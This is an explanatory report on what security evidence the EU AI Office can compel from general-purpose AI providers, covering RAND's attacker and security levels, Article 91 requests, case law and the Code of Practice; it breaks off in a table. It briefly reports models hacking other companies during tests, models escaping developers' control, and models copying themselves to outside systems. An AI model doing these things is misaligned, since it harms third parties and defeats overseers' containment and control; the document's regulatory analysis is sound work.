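# Security evidence the EU AI Office can demand from providers of general-purpose AI models

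## Model weights, state attackers and the duty to protect

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to protect those models against theft and attack. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks, and its provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by the end of that month it had used them to question leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

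Security evidence is any material a provider can submit when the AI Office requests it, including certificates, audit reports, results of test attacks, access logs and records of how the company manages insider threats. Assessing this evidence requires knowing what an attacker would be trying to steal.

### What a thief takes

A language model consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers called weights. The architecture determines how the weights turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on huge amounts of text, comparing its predictions with the actual text, and adjusting the weights slightly. The Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 by which providers can show that they meet the AI Act, calls the weights model parameters. They are stored in files, which run to terabytes for the largest models.

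*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argues that a model's weights are the product of everything expensive in its development. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model takes computing power, data and methods, whereas a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, parts of which the weights may reveal, and enough computers to run the model. The report puts the running cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a language model processes.

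Nobody can take back stolen model weights, because the thief can make more copies and run them on machines the provider cannot reach. The provider cannot monitor the people using those copies or close their accounts. It may not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

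A state that steals model weights mainly gains time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 study, points out that stolen weights are ready to use, since the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research of its own. Stolen research methods, by contrast, are described as worth little to a thief without computing power and engineers, but able to improve every model that a well-equipped thief builds afterwards. The paper rates the methods as more valuable in some respects. The two thefts overlap, though, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

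Weights are also easier to guard than methods, which spread through code, documents and people's memories. A file of several terabytes is slow to move, and most people who work with a model never need to read the file itself. A provider can therefore keep the weights in a few places and monitor the data that leaves them.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How closely a provider must guard its model weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's 2024 study divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5).

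| Class of attack | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
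| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; the insider has access to sensitive systems | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | SL4 |
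| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, and one intelligence service can run operations of several classes. State attackers proper begin at OC4. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations of that size a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritise above all others. If a provider claims to be secure against "state attackers" without further detail, it could mean either class, although an OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation.

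RAND defines both SL4 and SL5 in terms that stop short of a guarantee. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions. RAND is more tentative about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

To fill the levels with content, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated from the experts' answers how feasible each was for each class of attacker. As a rule, a defence then went into the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it answers. The levels are cumulative:

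- At SL2 the weights sit only on servers, never on laptops, and the organisation logs all sensitive interactions with them.
- SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, test attacks by an elite outside team, and two independent layers of security.
- SL4 asks for four independent layers, isolated storage, and hardware that caps how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, for instance, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out.
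- SL5 asks for eight independent layers. Except for the copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world.

RAND warns that these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, which matters when checking a provider's reply against them. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A provider that encrypts every disk can still lose its weights if an engineer takes a bribe or an attacker finds a forgotten second copy on a less secure server.

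RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible." It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the measures SL5 requires still needed development, and a company that wanted all of them would probably need help from national security agencies.

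The experts behind the scale agreed on its lower end but much less on its upper end. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a provider must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and whether a cap on outgoing data is an excellent defence or a useless one that severely disrupts ordinary work. "SL4" in a provider's reply therefore refers to a contested list of measures, and a regulator will learn more from the measures themselves than from the label.

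In its scale, RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. It notes that a company will find its weights much harder to protect if its own government's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. This matters in Europe because many of the models on the market come from abroad.

### What developers have reached since

There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. In her talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, and that perhaps a few very advanced ones had begun work on parts of SL4. She stressed that nobody states this publicly and that the estimate was her own. If she is right, most leading developers were at least one full level below what RAND thinks is needed against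 a routine state operation. But a regulator could not base a finding on one informed person's guess from an undated talk.

RAND's 2026 study applies the attacker classes and security levels from 2024 to research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers might already have the measures for the lower levels, which follow good industry practice. They expect the two highest levels to require deep changes in how a company works and possibly government support. Their judgement is about methods, so it applies only partly to weights, and they name no developer that has reached a given level. In *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the newsletter multipliercg describes a task force that is building prototypes for the top level, SL5, and trying to turn it into a standard that AI companies can adopt. It also describes developers' security teams as keen to raise protection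 but wary of slowing development.

### The duty in Article 55(1)(d)

The AI Act contains no scale of attackers. Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or specify which attackers the protection must withstand.

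A recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, gives some help. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. The text in the European Commission's *Recital 115* adds four things:

- Protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle, so a provider cannot wait until release to begin.
- It should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, attempts to get round safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft.
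- Providers could achieve it by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, with means that include operational security, specific policies, technical solutions, and both cyber and physical access controls.
- All of this should be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks involved.

The recital names both theft and weights, so questions about either fall within the duty. It does not mention states. The argument that a provider must withstand an intelligence service therefore has to rest on the last point: the more harm a stolen model could do, and the more a state would want it, the more protection is needed to count as adequate. A provider can reply that no company can be expected to do what RAND called impossible in 2024. That reply is strong for SL5 but much weaker for SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. Signatories of the Code of Practice fill the gap with their own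 Security Goal, which specifies the attackers they intend to stop.

The AI Office seems to take a broad view of security. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Office's first questions on safety and security as covering physical, human and AI-related risks.

The duty applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes the definition, which covers models with high-impact capabilities whose effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security or fundamental rights can spread at scale. In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. The law presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named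 GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, though newer models have since overtaken them all. The European Commission notes in its FAQ that it may change the threshold and can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its autonomy or its use of tools.

Several situations at the edge of the duty will come up in requests and replies:

- **Models inside products.** The duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in a system or product, as the European Commission's *Recital 114* makes clear.
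- **Models in internal use.** A model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from the exemption. A provider therefore cannot assume that the weights of a model it uses only in-house are out of reach.
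- **Models that someone else has modified.** A company that fine-tunes another's model becomes a provider only exceptionally, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
- **Open models.** An open licence does not lift the duty from a model with systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. Once a provider has published the weights, however, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. Questions about theft then make sense only for the time before publication and for models still unpublished.
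- **Older models.** The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. A request that covers several models should list them by name and date of release.

### What a piece of evidence can show

A provider might tell the AI Office that nobody can copy its weights without a second person's approval, a kind of control that RAND places at SL3. The written rule and the storage system's settings are evidence that the control existed, but only on the day someone wrote the rule or exported the settings.

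To show that the control worked over a period, such as January to June, the provider needs dated records of every copy and every approval, and the result of a check that the two lists match. Such a check can show that an administrator bypassed the rule in March, which no policy document would reveal.

A flawless record does not show whether the control would hold against a named attacker. The rule blocks an employee who acts alone, but an OC4 service with 100 people and a year to work can recruit the second approver as well, or find an unknown flaw in the approval software, and the lists of copies and approvals may still match. Evidence on this point has to come from people who attack the control, or who work through each way around it, assuming that attacker's staff, time and money.

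A year without a known theft does not show that a provider's model weights are secure. RAND reports that most skilled groups that establish themselves in a victim's network stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

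## What a request for information can compel

The AI Office gets security evidence when a provider volunteers it or when the Commission demands it under Article 91 of the AI Act. A provider can choose what to show when it volunteers evidence, but it must supply whatever a request for information specifies. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for a false or incomplete answer.

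No EU court has yet ruled on Article 91. The closest guidance comes from competition law, under which the Commission has sent companies compulsory questions since the 1960s and the EU courts have set limits on those questions. Those rulings apply only by analogy, because competition investigations start from a suspected offence, whereas Article 91 also serves routine supervision. A court could treat this difference as a reason to allow either wider or narrower questions.

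### Article 91, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission may ask a provider for "the documentation drawn up by the provider in accordance with Articles 53 and 55" and any additional information necessary to assess the provider's compliance. Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those whose models have systemic risk, including cybersecurity duties. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, but it can use this article to request information only from the provider, not from an auditor or a cloud host.

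The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but they give providers of general-purpose models no reason to wait. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were under negotiation, noted that the delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

Paragraph 2 allows the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said the Office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The structured dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot use the lack of one as a reason to refuse to answer.

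Under paragraph 3, the Commission may also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Office. The panel must show that it needs the information for its own tasks and that the request is proportionate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the request goes through a rapporteur, and at least a third of the members (20 people) must approve it. Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products can also prompt a request. According to Mondaq, they have a right to complain to the Office, and a well-supported complaint can give it a factual basis to start from.

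Paragraph 4 lists what every request must contain: its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It sets no minimum time for replying.

Paragraph 5 requires the provider or its representative to supply the information. Lawyers may answer for the provider, which remains fully responsible for any errors or gaps. The security team should therefore read the final text before the lawyers send it, because an edit for style can turn "we log most reads of the weights" into "we log reads of the weights".

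In HeidelbergCement (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request for information because the Commission had not stated its purpose clearly enough. The request came from an investigation into a suspected cement cartel. It contained an extraordinary number of questions and described the Commission's suspicions only in vague and generic terms, although the Commission had been investigating for more than two years. A company has to be able to see why the Commission wants the information, both to judge whether it must answer and to defend itself.

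Article 91 also requires the request to state its purpose, but not a suspicion. "To assess compliance with the AI Act" would probably be too vague for a long list of questions about security. A safer purpose would be to assess whether a named model's weights were adequately protected against theft between 1 January and 30 June 2026, as Article 55(1)(d) requires. The Court may accept a less precise purpose in a first request than in a fifth, when the AI Office already knows enough to be precise.

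It is less clear how a provider can challenge a request it thinks is unlawful. Competition law has two forms of request, a simple request that a company may decline and a formal decision that it must obey but can challenge in court. Mondaq describes the same two forms for the AI systems that the Office supervises. Article 91 has only one form, which is binding, though the text does not call it a decision. A provider could ask the EU courts to annul the request, arguing that they can review it because it creates a legal duty, or it could refuse to answer and contest the fine. Refusing is riskier, because a provider that is wrong will already have broken the law.

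### Required documents and additional information

Almost everything that could show how well a provider guards its weights is "additional information", because the documents the Act requires deal mainly with what a model is, how the provider trained it and how it behaves.

Annex XI, the Act's list of minimum technical documentation under Article 53, has no entry for the protection of weights. It requires the provider to state the number of parameters, but not where it stores them or who can read them. For models with systemic risk, the annex also requires evaluation results, a description of the system architecture and, where applicable, an account of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not mention red-team exercises against the company, in which testers try to reach the weights.

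Article 55 does little to fill this gap. It requires providers to document adversarial testing of the model and serious incidents, but the cybersecurity duty in point (d) does not specify any records they must keep.

| Artifact | Part of Article 91(1) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model, its training and its evaluation | Required documents | Annex XI lists them |
| Adversarial tests of the model | Required documents | Annex XI and Article 55(1)(a) |
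| Records of serious incidents | Required documents | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Security Goal and Model Report | Probably required documents, for signatories of the Code of Practice | Signatories write them to show that they meet Article 55 |
| ISO 27001 certificate (a certifier's confirmation that a company manages security according to an international standard) | Additional information | No article requires one |
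| SOC 2 report (an accounting firm's report on a company's controls) | Additional information | No article requires one |
| Third-party security audit | Additional information | No article requires one |
| Report of a red-team exercise against the company | Additional information | Annex XI covers only tests of the model |
| Access logs for the weights | Additional information | Article 55(1)(d) names no records |
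| Insider-risk records | Additional information | Article 55(1)(d) names no records |

The Office could argue for a broader reading. If a provider writes a security policy to meet Article 55(1)(d), the policy is arguably drawn up "in accordance with" Article 55 and belongs with the required documents. That argument works for policies and plans but is weaker for a SOC 2 report, which companies usually buy to reassure customers and would have bought without the AI Act.

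The classification matters because the word "necessary" applies only to additional information. For a required document, the Office can cite the provider's duty to have it. For a SOC 2 report, the Office should be able to explain how the report helps it judge the protection of the weights. In competition law, the test for necessity is fairly easy to meet. The Commission must reasonably be able to suppose, when it asks, that the information will help it establish whether the infringement took place. A SOC 2 report on the servers that store weights would easily pass such a test, but one on the provider's payroll software would not, unless that software shares a login system with the servers.

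A request can cite both parts of Article 91(1) for the same item, which avoids a dispute over which part covers it. The request should still give a reason for each group of items.

### Evidence that does not exist yet

A provider may reply that it has no document on a point. Whether the Office can make it write one depends on whether the provider already has the facts or would have to gather them.

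The AI Office can more easily compel a provider to supply facts that the provider already has. In Orkem (374/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that a company under investigation must cooperate actively, which includes handing over documents it has and supplying facts it knows. In Qualcomm (C-466/19 P, 2021), the Court upheld a request for information that the chipmaker had challenged as unnecessary and too burdensome. By analogy, the Office can probably require a provider to list every copy of a model's weights, extract six months of entries from an access log or explain in writing how staff approve a copy. Each task can take days and produce a new document, but the facts are already in the provider's systems or known to its employees.

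A new audit or red-team exercise is different, because nobody knows the result until someone carries it out. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court in HeidelbergCement, argued that a company's duty to cooperate does not extend to building the Commission's case for it. His opinion did not bind the Court, but it fits the wording of Article 91, which requires a provider to supply information, not to commission investigations. Article 92 separately covers the Commission's own evaluations of models, and Article 93 covers measures that it can request from providers.

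The Office could reply that Article 55 obliges the provider to *ensure* adequate protection, and that a provider can hardly know it has done so if it has never tested its controls. Ordering a test would then only make the provider find out what it should already have known. This is a good argument for finding that the provider has breached Article 55, but the power to request information still does not include the power to order an audit.

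The Office should ask whether an independent auditor has examined the weight storage, when, and what the audit covered. If there has been no audit, the Office should ask how the provider knows that its controls work. "There has been no audit" is a complete answer to the first question, and it is more useful evidence than an audit that a provider commissions in a hurry with the narrowest possible scope.

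Article 91 contains no duty to preserve records, so if a provider deletes its logs after 90 days, a request made 100 days after they were created will come too late to obtain them. The Office can ask early for the retention period and set a short deadline for anything close to deletion. A provider that receives such a request should suspend routine deletion at once. If it lets the logs expire while it drafts its reply, it will have made its own answer incomplete and will have difficulty showing that the loss was accidental.

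### Reports under confidentiality agreements

Providers receive many security reports on the condition that they keep them confidential. An auditor may forbid its client to pass on a report, and a cloud company that hosts a model's weights may require customers to sign a confidentiality agreement before it shares its SOC 2 report.

A provider that has a copy of a report covered by a confidentiality agreement should expect to have to hand it over. A private contract cannot cancel a duty under EU law, and confidentiality agreements commonly allow any disclosure that the law requires. Some agreements oblige the provider to warn the other party first, so it should send that notice when the request arrives. The Commission also has confidentiality duties, which weakens the argument that giving it the report would make the report public.

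If the provider has no copy, the Office has fewer options, because Article 91 lets it write only to the provider of the model concerned. In a competition case it could also write directly to the auditor or the cloud company, because competition law allows questions to third parties. A cloud host that develops its own models, as Google and Microsoft do, has to answer requests about those models, but hosting a customer's model does not make it that model's provider.

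If the provider's contract with the host entitles it to the host's audit reports, the Office can argue that the provider controls the information and must ask for it. Orkem refers to documents in a company's possession, so it does not clearly support that argument. The Office can avoid the question by requesting the contract itself and any correspondence in which the provider sought the reports. The response will also show whether the provider ever asked its host for evidence about the servers that store its weights.

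### Reports commissioned through lawyers

After a break-in, American companies often have an outside law firm hire the investigators, so that the report counts as part of the legal advice and stays out of later lawsuits. That report may be the best account of how the attacker moved through the provider's network.

EU law also protects communications between lawyers and clients, but more narrowly. Akzo Nobel (C-550/07 P, 2010) confirmed that, in competition investigations, a communication is protected only if it serves the client's rights of defence and comes from an independent lawyer. The Court held that in-house lawyers are not independent, whatever the rules of their profession. AM&S (155/79, 1982) limits the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. If the EU courts apply these rules to the AI Act, the AI Office could demand a report that a Californian law firm commissioned,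 even if the report is privileged in California.

Technical reports face a further obstacle to protection. In an earlier judgment in the Akzo case, the General Court accepted that preparatory papers can be protected if the company drew them up exclusively to obtain legal advice for its defence. Discussing a paper with a lawyer was not enough. A report that tells engineers which servers to rebuild is clearly also meant for repairs, so a provider would find it hard to call its purpose exclusively legal.

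The provider has a real interest in withholding the report, because handing it to the Commission may weaken the provider's claim to privilege in American courts, where customers or investors may be suing it. The two sides can often settle the matter without the report, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts. The Office can ask for the date of entry, the accounts the intruder used, the systems the intruder reached and the logs the investigators worked from. For any document it withholds, the provider should state the author, recipients, date and purpose, so that the Office can test the claim without reading the contents.

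Orkem also limits how the Office may word its questions. The Commission may demand facts and documents even when they help to prove an infringement, but it may not force a company to admit the infringement. It may ask "How many people could read the weight files on 1 March 2026?" but not "Why did you fail to protect the weights adequately?", because answering the second question would concede what the Commission has to prove.

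### Secrecy under American law

Some evidence about state attackers comes from non-EU governments that require it to be kept secret. A provider in the United States may hold classified warnings about a foreign intelligence service, or be under a US government order not to disclose a demand for data. Export controls can also restrict which technical details it sends abroad.

Article 91 contains no exception for classified material, so by its terms an answer that omits such material is incomplete. The Commission could argue that a company that sells into the EU must comply with EU law and resolve any conflict with its own country's law at home. But few executives would commit a crime in their own country to avoid a fine in another, and Article 101 requires the Commission to weigh the gravity of an infringement and respect proportionality. A provider that has openly explained the obstacle and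 sought permission to disclose would have a respectable defence.

In a related case, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted that it could happen again.

A provider should withhold only what the law bars it from disclosing. A warning about a particular spy may be classified, but the number of people with access to the weights almost certainly is not. The provider can describe in general terms what it is withholding, name the law that prevents disclosure and the authority that could lift the ban, and answer everything else. The Office should give no credit for evidence it cannot see. If a provider says that its own government tested its defences and was satisfied, but that the results are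 secret, the Office should treat this as an unsupported claim.

### What a bad answer costs

The Commission can fine a provider as much for failing to answer a request for information as for failing to protect its model's weights. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the maximum is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Point (b) covers providers that ignore a request or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or through negligence.

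The lower fines sometimes quoted do not apply to these answers. The Act also sets a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Mondaq places it in Article 99(5), which concerns AI systems and misleading information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify such systems. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, puts the lower end of the Act's fines at 1.5%, which is also not the maximum for model providers.

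Waiting for a reminder is also risky, because the wording of Article 101, point (b), already covers a provider that misses the first deadline. Euractiv describes a process in which the Commission sends a second request if the company does not reply, and can fine it only after that. The Commission may well proceed this way, but Article 101 does not require it to.

It is unclear whether the fine also covers documents that a provider volunteers, because the phrase about misleading information is not expressly tied to a request. The better reading is probably that the fine covers only answers to requests, since Article 91 obliges the Commission to warn of the fine in each request. The Office therefore has a reason to repeat a question in a formal request if it intends to rely on the informal answer.

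Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists its rules on opening and closing proceedings, access to the file, confidential information and time limits. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

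### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests in the last week of August 2026, in two sets. One covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and training data.

The security questions followed incidents that summer. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission at the end of July about cases in which their models hacked into other companies during tests, and an official said the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the security questions were mainly about how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model. These questions covered cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators,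 what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission could see that a document was missing before it sent a request. It could not identify security failures this way, because the Act requires no public document on security and an outsider cannot tell from a provider's website whether its model weights are safe.

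Sources disagree on the date of the requests and the number of recipients. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation of them on 26 August, the day of the Euractiv interview. Euractiv and Mondaq both count more than 30 recipients for the copyright set alone. Borak gives the same figure for both sets combined, with recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

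Virkkunen's later figures support Borak. In *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, she speaks of about 10 companies for security and about 20 for copyright, or roughly 30 in all. The figure of more than 30 for copyright alone is probably a misunderstanding of that total.

She also confirmed to the Polish press that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients, but did not make clear which set each had received. *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, reports that the Commission questioned all large developers about security, including Google. In August, however, Virkkunen had told Euractiv that not every provider received the request, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. The Commission may have sent more requests in between,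 or the newspaper may have generalised. Either way, a provider's absence from the August list does not mean the Office had no concerns about it.

The requests came with guidance on how outside evaluations should work, as Virkkunen told the Polish press. She gave more detail about the security questions on 9 October, in her opening remarks at a special meeting of the scientific panel on models that had escaped their developers' control. The questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office therefore uses "security" to mean containing a model as well as preventing its theft. A provider can do well on one and badly on the other, so a reply that merges them into a single account of "our security programme" will be hard to judge.

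The first public sign that voluntary disclosure had fallen short came five days later. According to Constantin's summary, Euronews reported that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin says her own outlet had not verified this. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or further ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as "investigating" both companies, but a request for information is a preliminary step and does not open proceedings for a fine.

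The Commission has disclosed little about the replies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP in early October that providers had already handed over information because of the rules, but declined to give details. None of these reports mentions a fine. The Office had about 125 staff by AFP's count, which is another reason to request 20 well-chosen documents rather than 2,000.

### Models that are not yet on the market

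A provider's most valuable weights may belong to a model it has not released. Whether the Office can ask about them is the most contested question about its powers, and the summer's incidents drew attention to it because they happened during testing.

The Commission takes the broad view that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Regnier told AFP, more narrowly, that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. In a speech in Dublin, Virkkunen said the duties apply to all advanced models placed on the European market, wherever the provider has its headquarters, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). Only the first of these statements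 would cover an unreleased model when there has been no loss of control.

Sceptics rely on Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and on the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models still in development. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to that phase. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing.

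The Act makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as a deliberate, temporary trial of a system outside the laboratory. The exception may not help the Office much, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory test hardly fits that definition. Theft fits it even less, since a thief can copy an unreleased model that has never run outside the provider's own servers.

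The text also gives the Commission arguments for supervising models before release. The recital on cybersecurity refers to the model's entire lifecycle. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk. A provider can learn this before training ends, and such early notice would be of little use if supervision began only at release.

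The sceptics are probably right about a model that exists only in development, because a recital cannot override an article. Their argument is weaker once the model is on the market, because the provider then falls under Article 55. The Office can then reasonably ask how the provider protected the weights during training, since a copy stolen before release is just as dangerous afterwards.

The Office can often avoid the dispute over unreleased models by asking about the systems that store weights. Providers rarely store each model separately, and the administrators who can reach the released weights can often reach the unreleased ones. A request can name a model already on the market and ask for information on every system that has stored its weights, everyone with access to those systems, and every test of their defences. The Office needs all of this to assess how well the released model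 is protected, and the answer will also cover the protection of anything else the provider keeps on the same servers.

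## Which attackers a provider says it can stop, and the papers it must hold

A provider that has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice must give the AI Office more security documents than the AI Act lists. It must name the attackers it intends to stop, describe its defences against them, and give the Office that description when it launches a model. When the Office requests information from a signatory, it can start from these documents and ask for the records that support them.

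### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which states which attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". It must also take account of the models' current and expected capabilities.

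The Code gives figures only for outside attackers. Its glossary defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no initial access to the target. The outside attacker in RAND's class OC3 is almost exactly the same, but with the budget in dollars.

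RAND's classes for state attackers, OC4 and OC5, start at ten times that staff and budget. The Code has no equivalent of either class and does not mention state attackers by name.

A provider can therefore meet its own goal with evidence that does little to show whether it could stop an intelligence service. For example, it might set a Security Goal that covers non-state groups and insiders, and state that it expects no other attackers. It might then hire ten skilled testers who try for three months to reach the weights and fail. This exercise fits the Code's definition well and supports the provider's claim about outsiders. It does not show what 100 people could do in a year if they could also intercept the provider's communications.

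### Whether a state attacker is "expected"

The Office can reply that a very capable model makes state attackers "expected", whatever the provider has written. Measure 6.1 ties the goal to the capabilities of the provider's models, and a state has more reason to steal a more capable model. RAND estimates that states can mount many OC4 operations each year, and a leading AI developer would struggle to explain why none of them would target it. Commitment 6, which includes the measure, also requires security that keeps the risk from model theft acceptable, and a goal that leaves out the most capable likely thief does not obviously achieve that.

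The provider's own forecasts may help the Office here. Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to estimate, in its safety framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. A provider that forecasts such a model within a year cannot easily claim that it will face the same attackers as before.

Providers have a serious counterargument, though, because the Code lets each signatory define its own goal and contains no test for "expected". A provider that accepts states as expected attackers could still limit its goal to broad state campaigns that try known techniques on thousands of companies. The goal would then formally include a state attacker. The Office has a strong argument that a leading provider must consider states, but a much weaker one about how large a state operation the provider must withstand. To dispute the size, the Office has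 to fall back on Article 55(1)(d) and argue about what is adequate for the model in question.

Spies employed by the provider are easier to bring within the Security Goal. Under the glossary, insider threats include hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, including people who have infiltrated the company for industrial espionage. They also include accidental leaks and models that copy themselves to outside systems. The definition applies regardless of who sent the infiltrator, so an engineer who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service is an insider, and every Security Goal must cover insiders.

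A state hacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password probably does not count as an insider, because Appendix 4.3 lists "compromised accounts" as an alternative to insider threats. The Code also does not specify the size of an insider operation, so a provider can claim to meet its security goal without planning for an insider recruited, trained and equipped by an intelligence service.

### How the drafts used RAND's levels

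The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set RAND's SL3 as the benchmark for protecting unreleased weights. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made SL3 an explicit minimum, but the final Code sets no level.

| Version | Minimum level | If the provider expects state attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | SL3 | Encouraged to implement SL4 or above and advance research on it |
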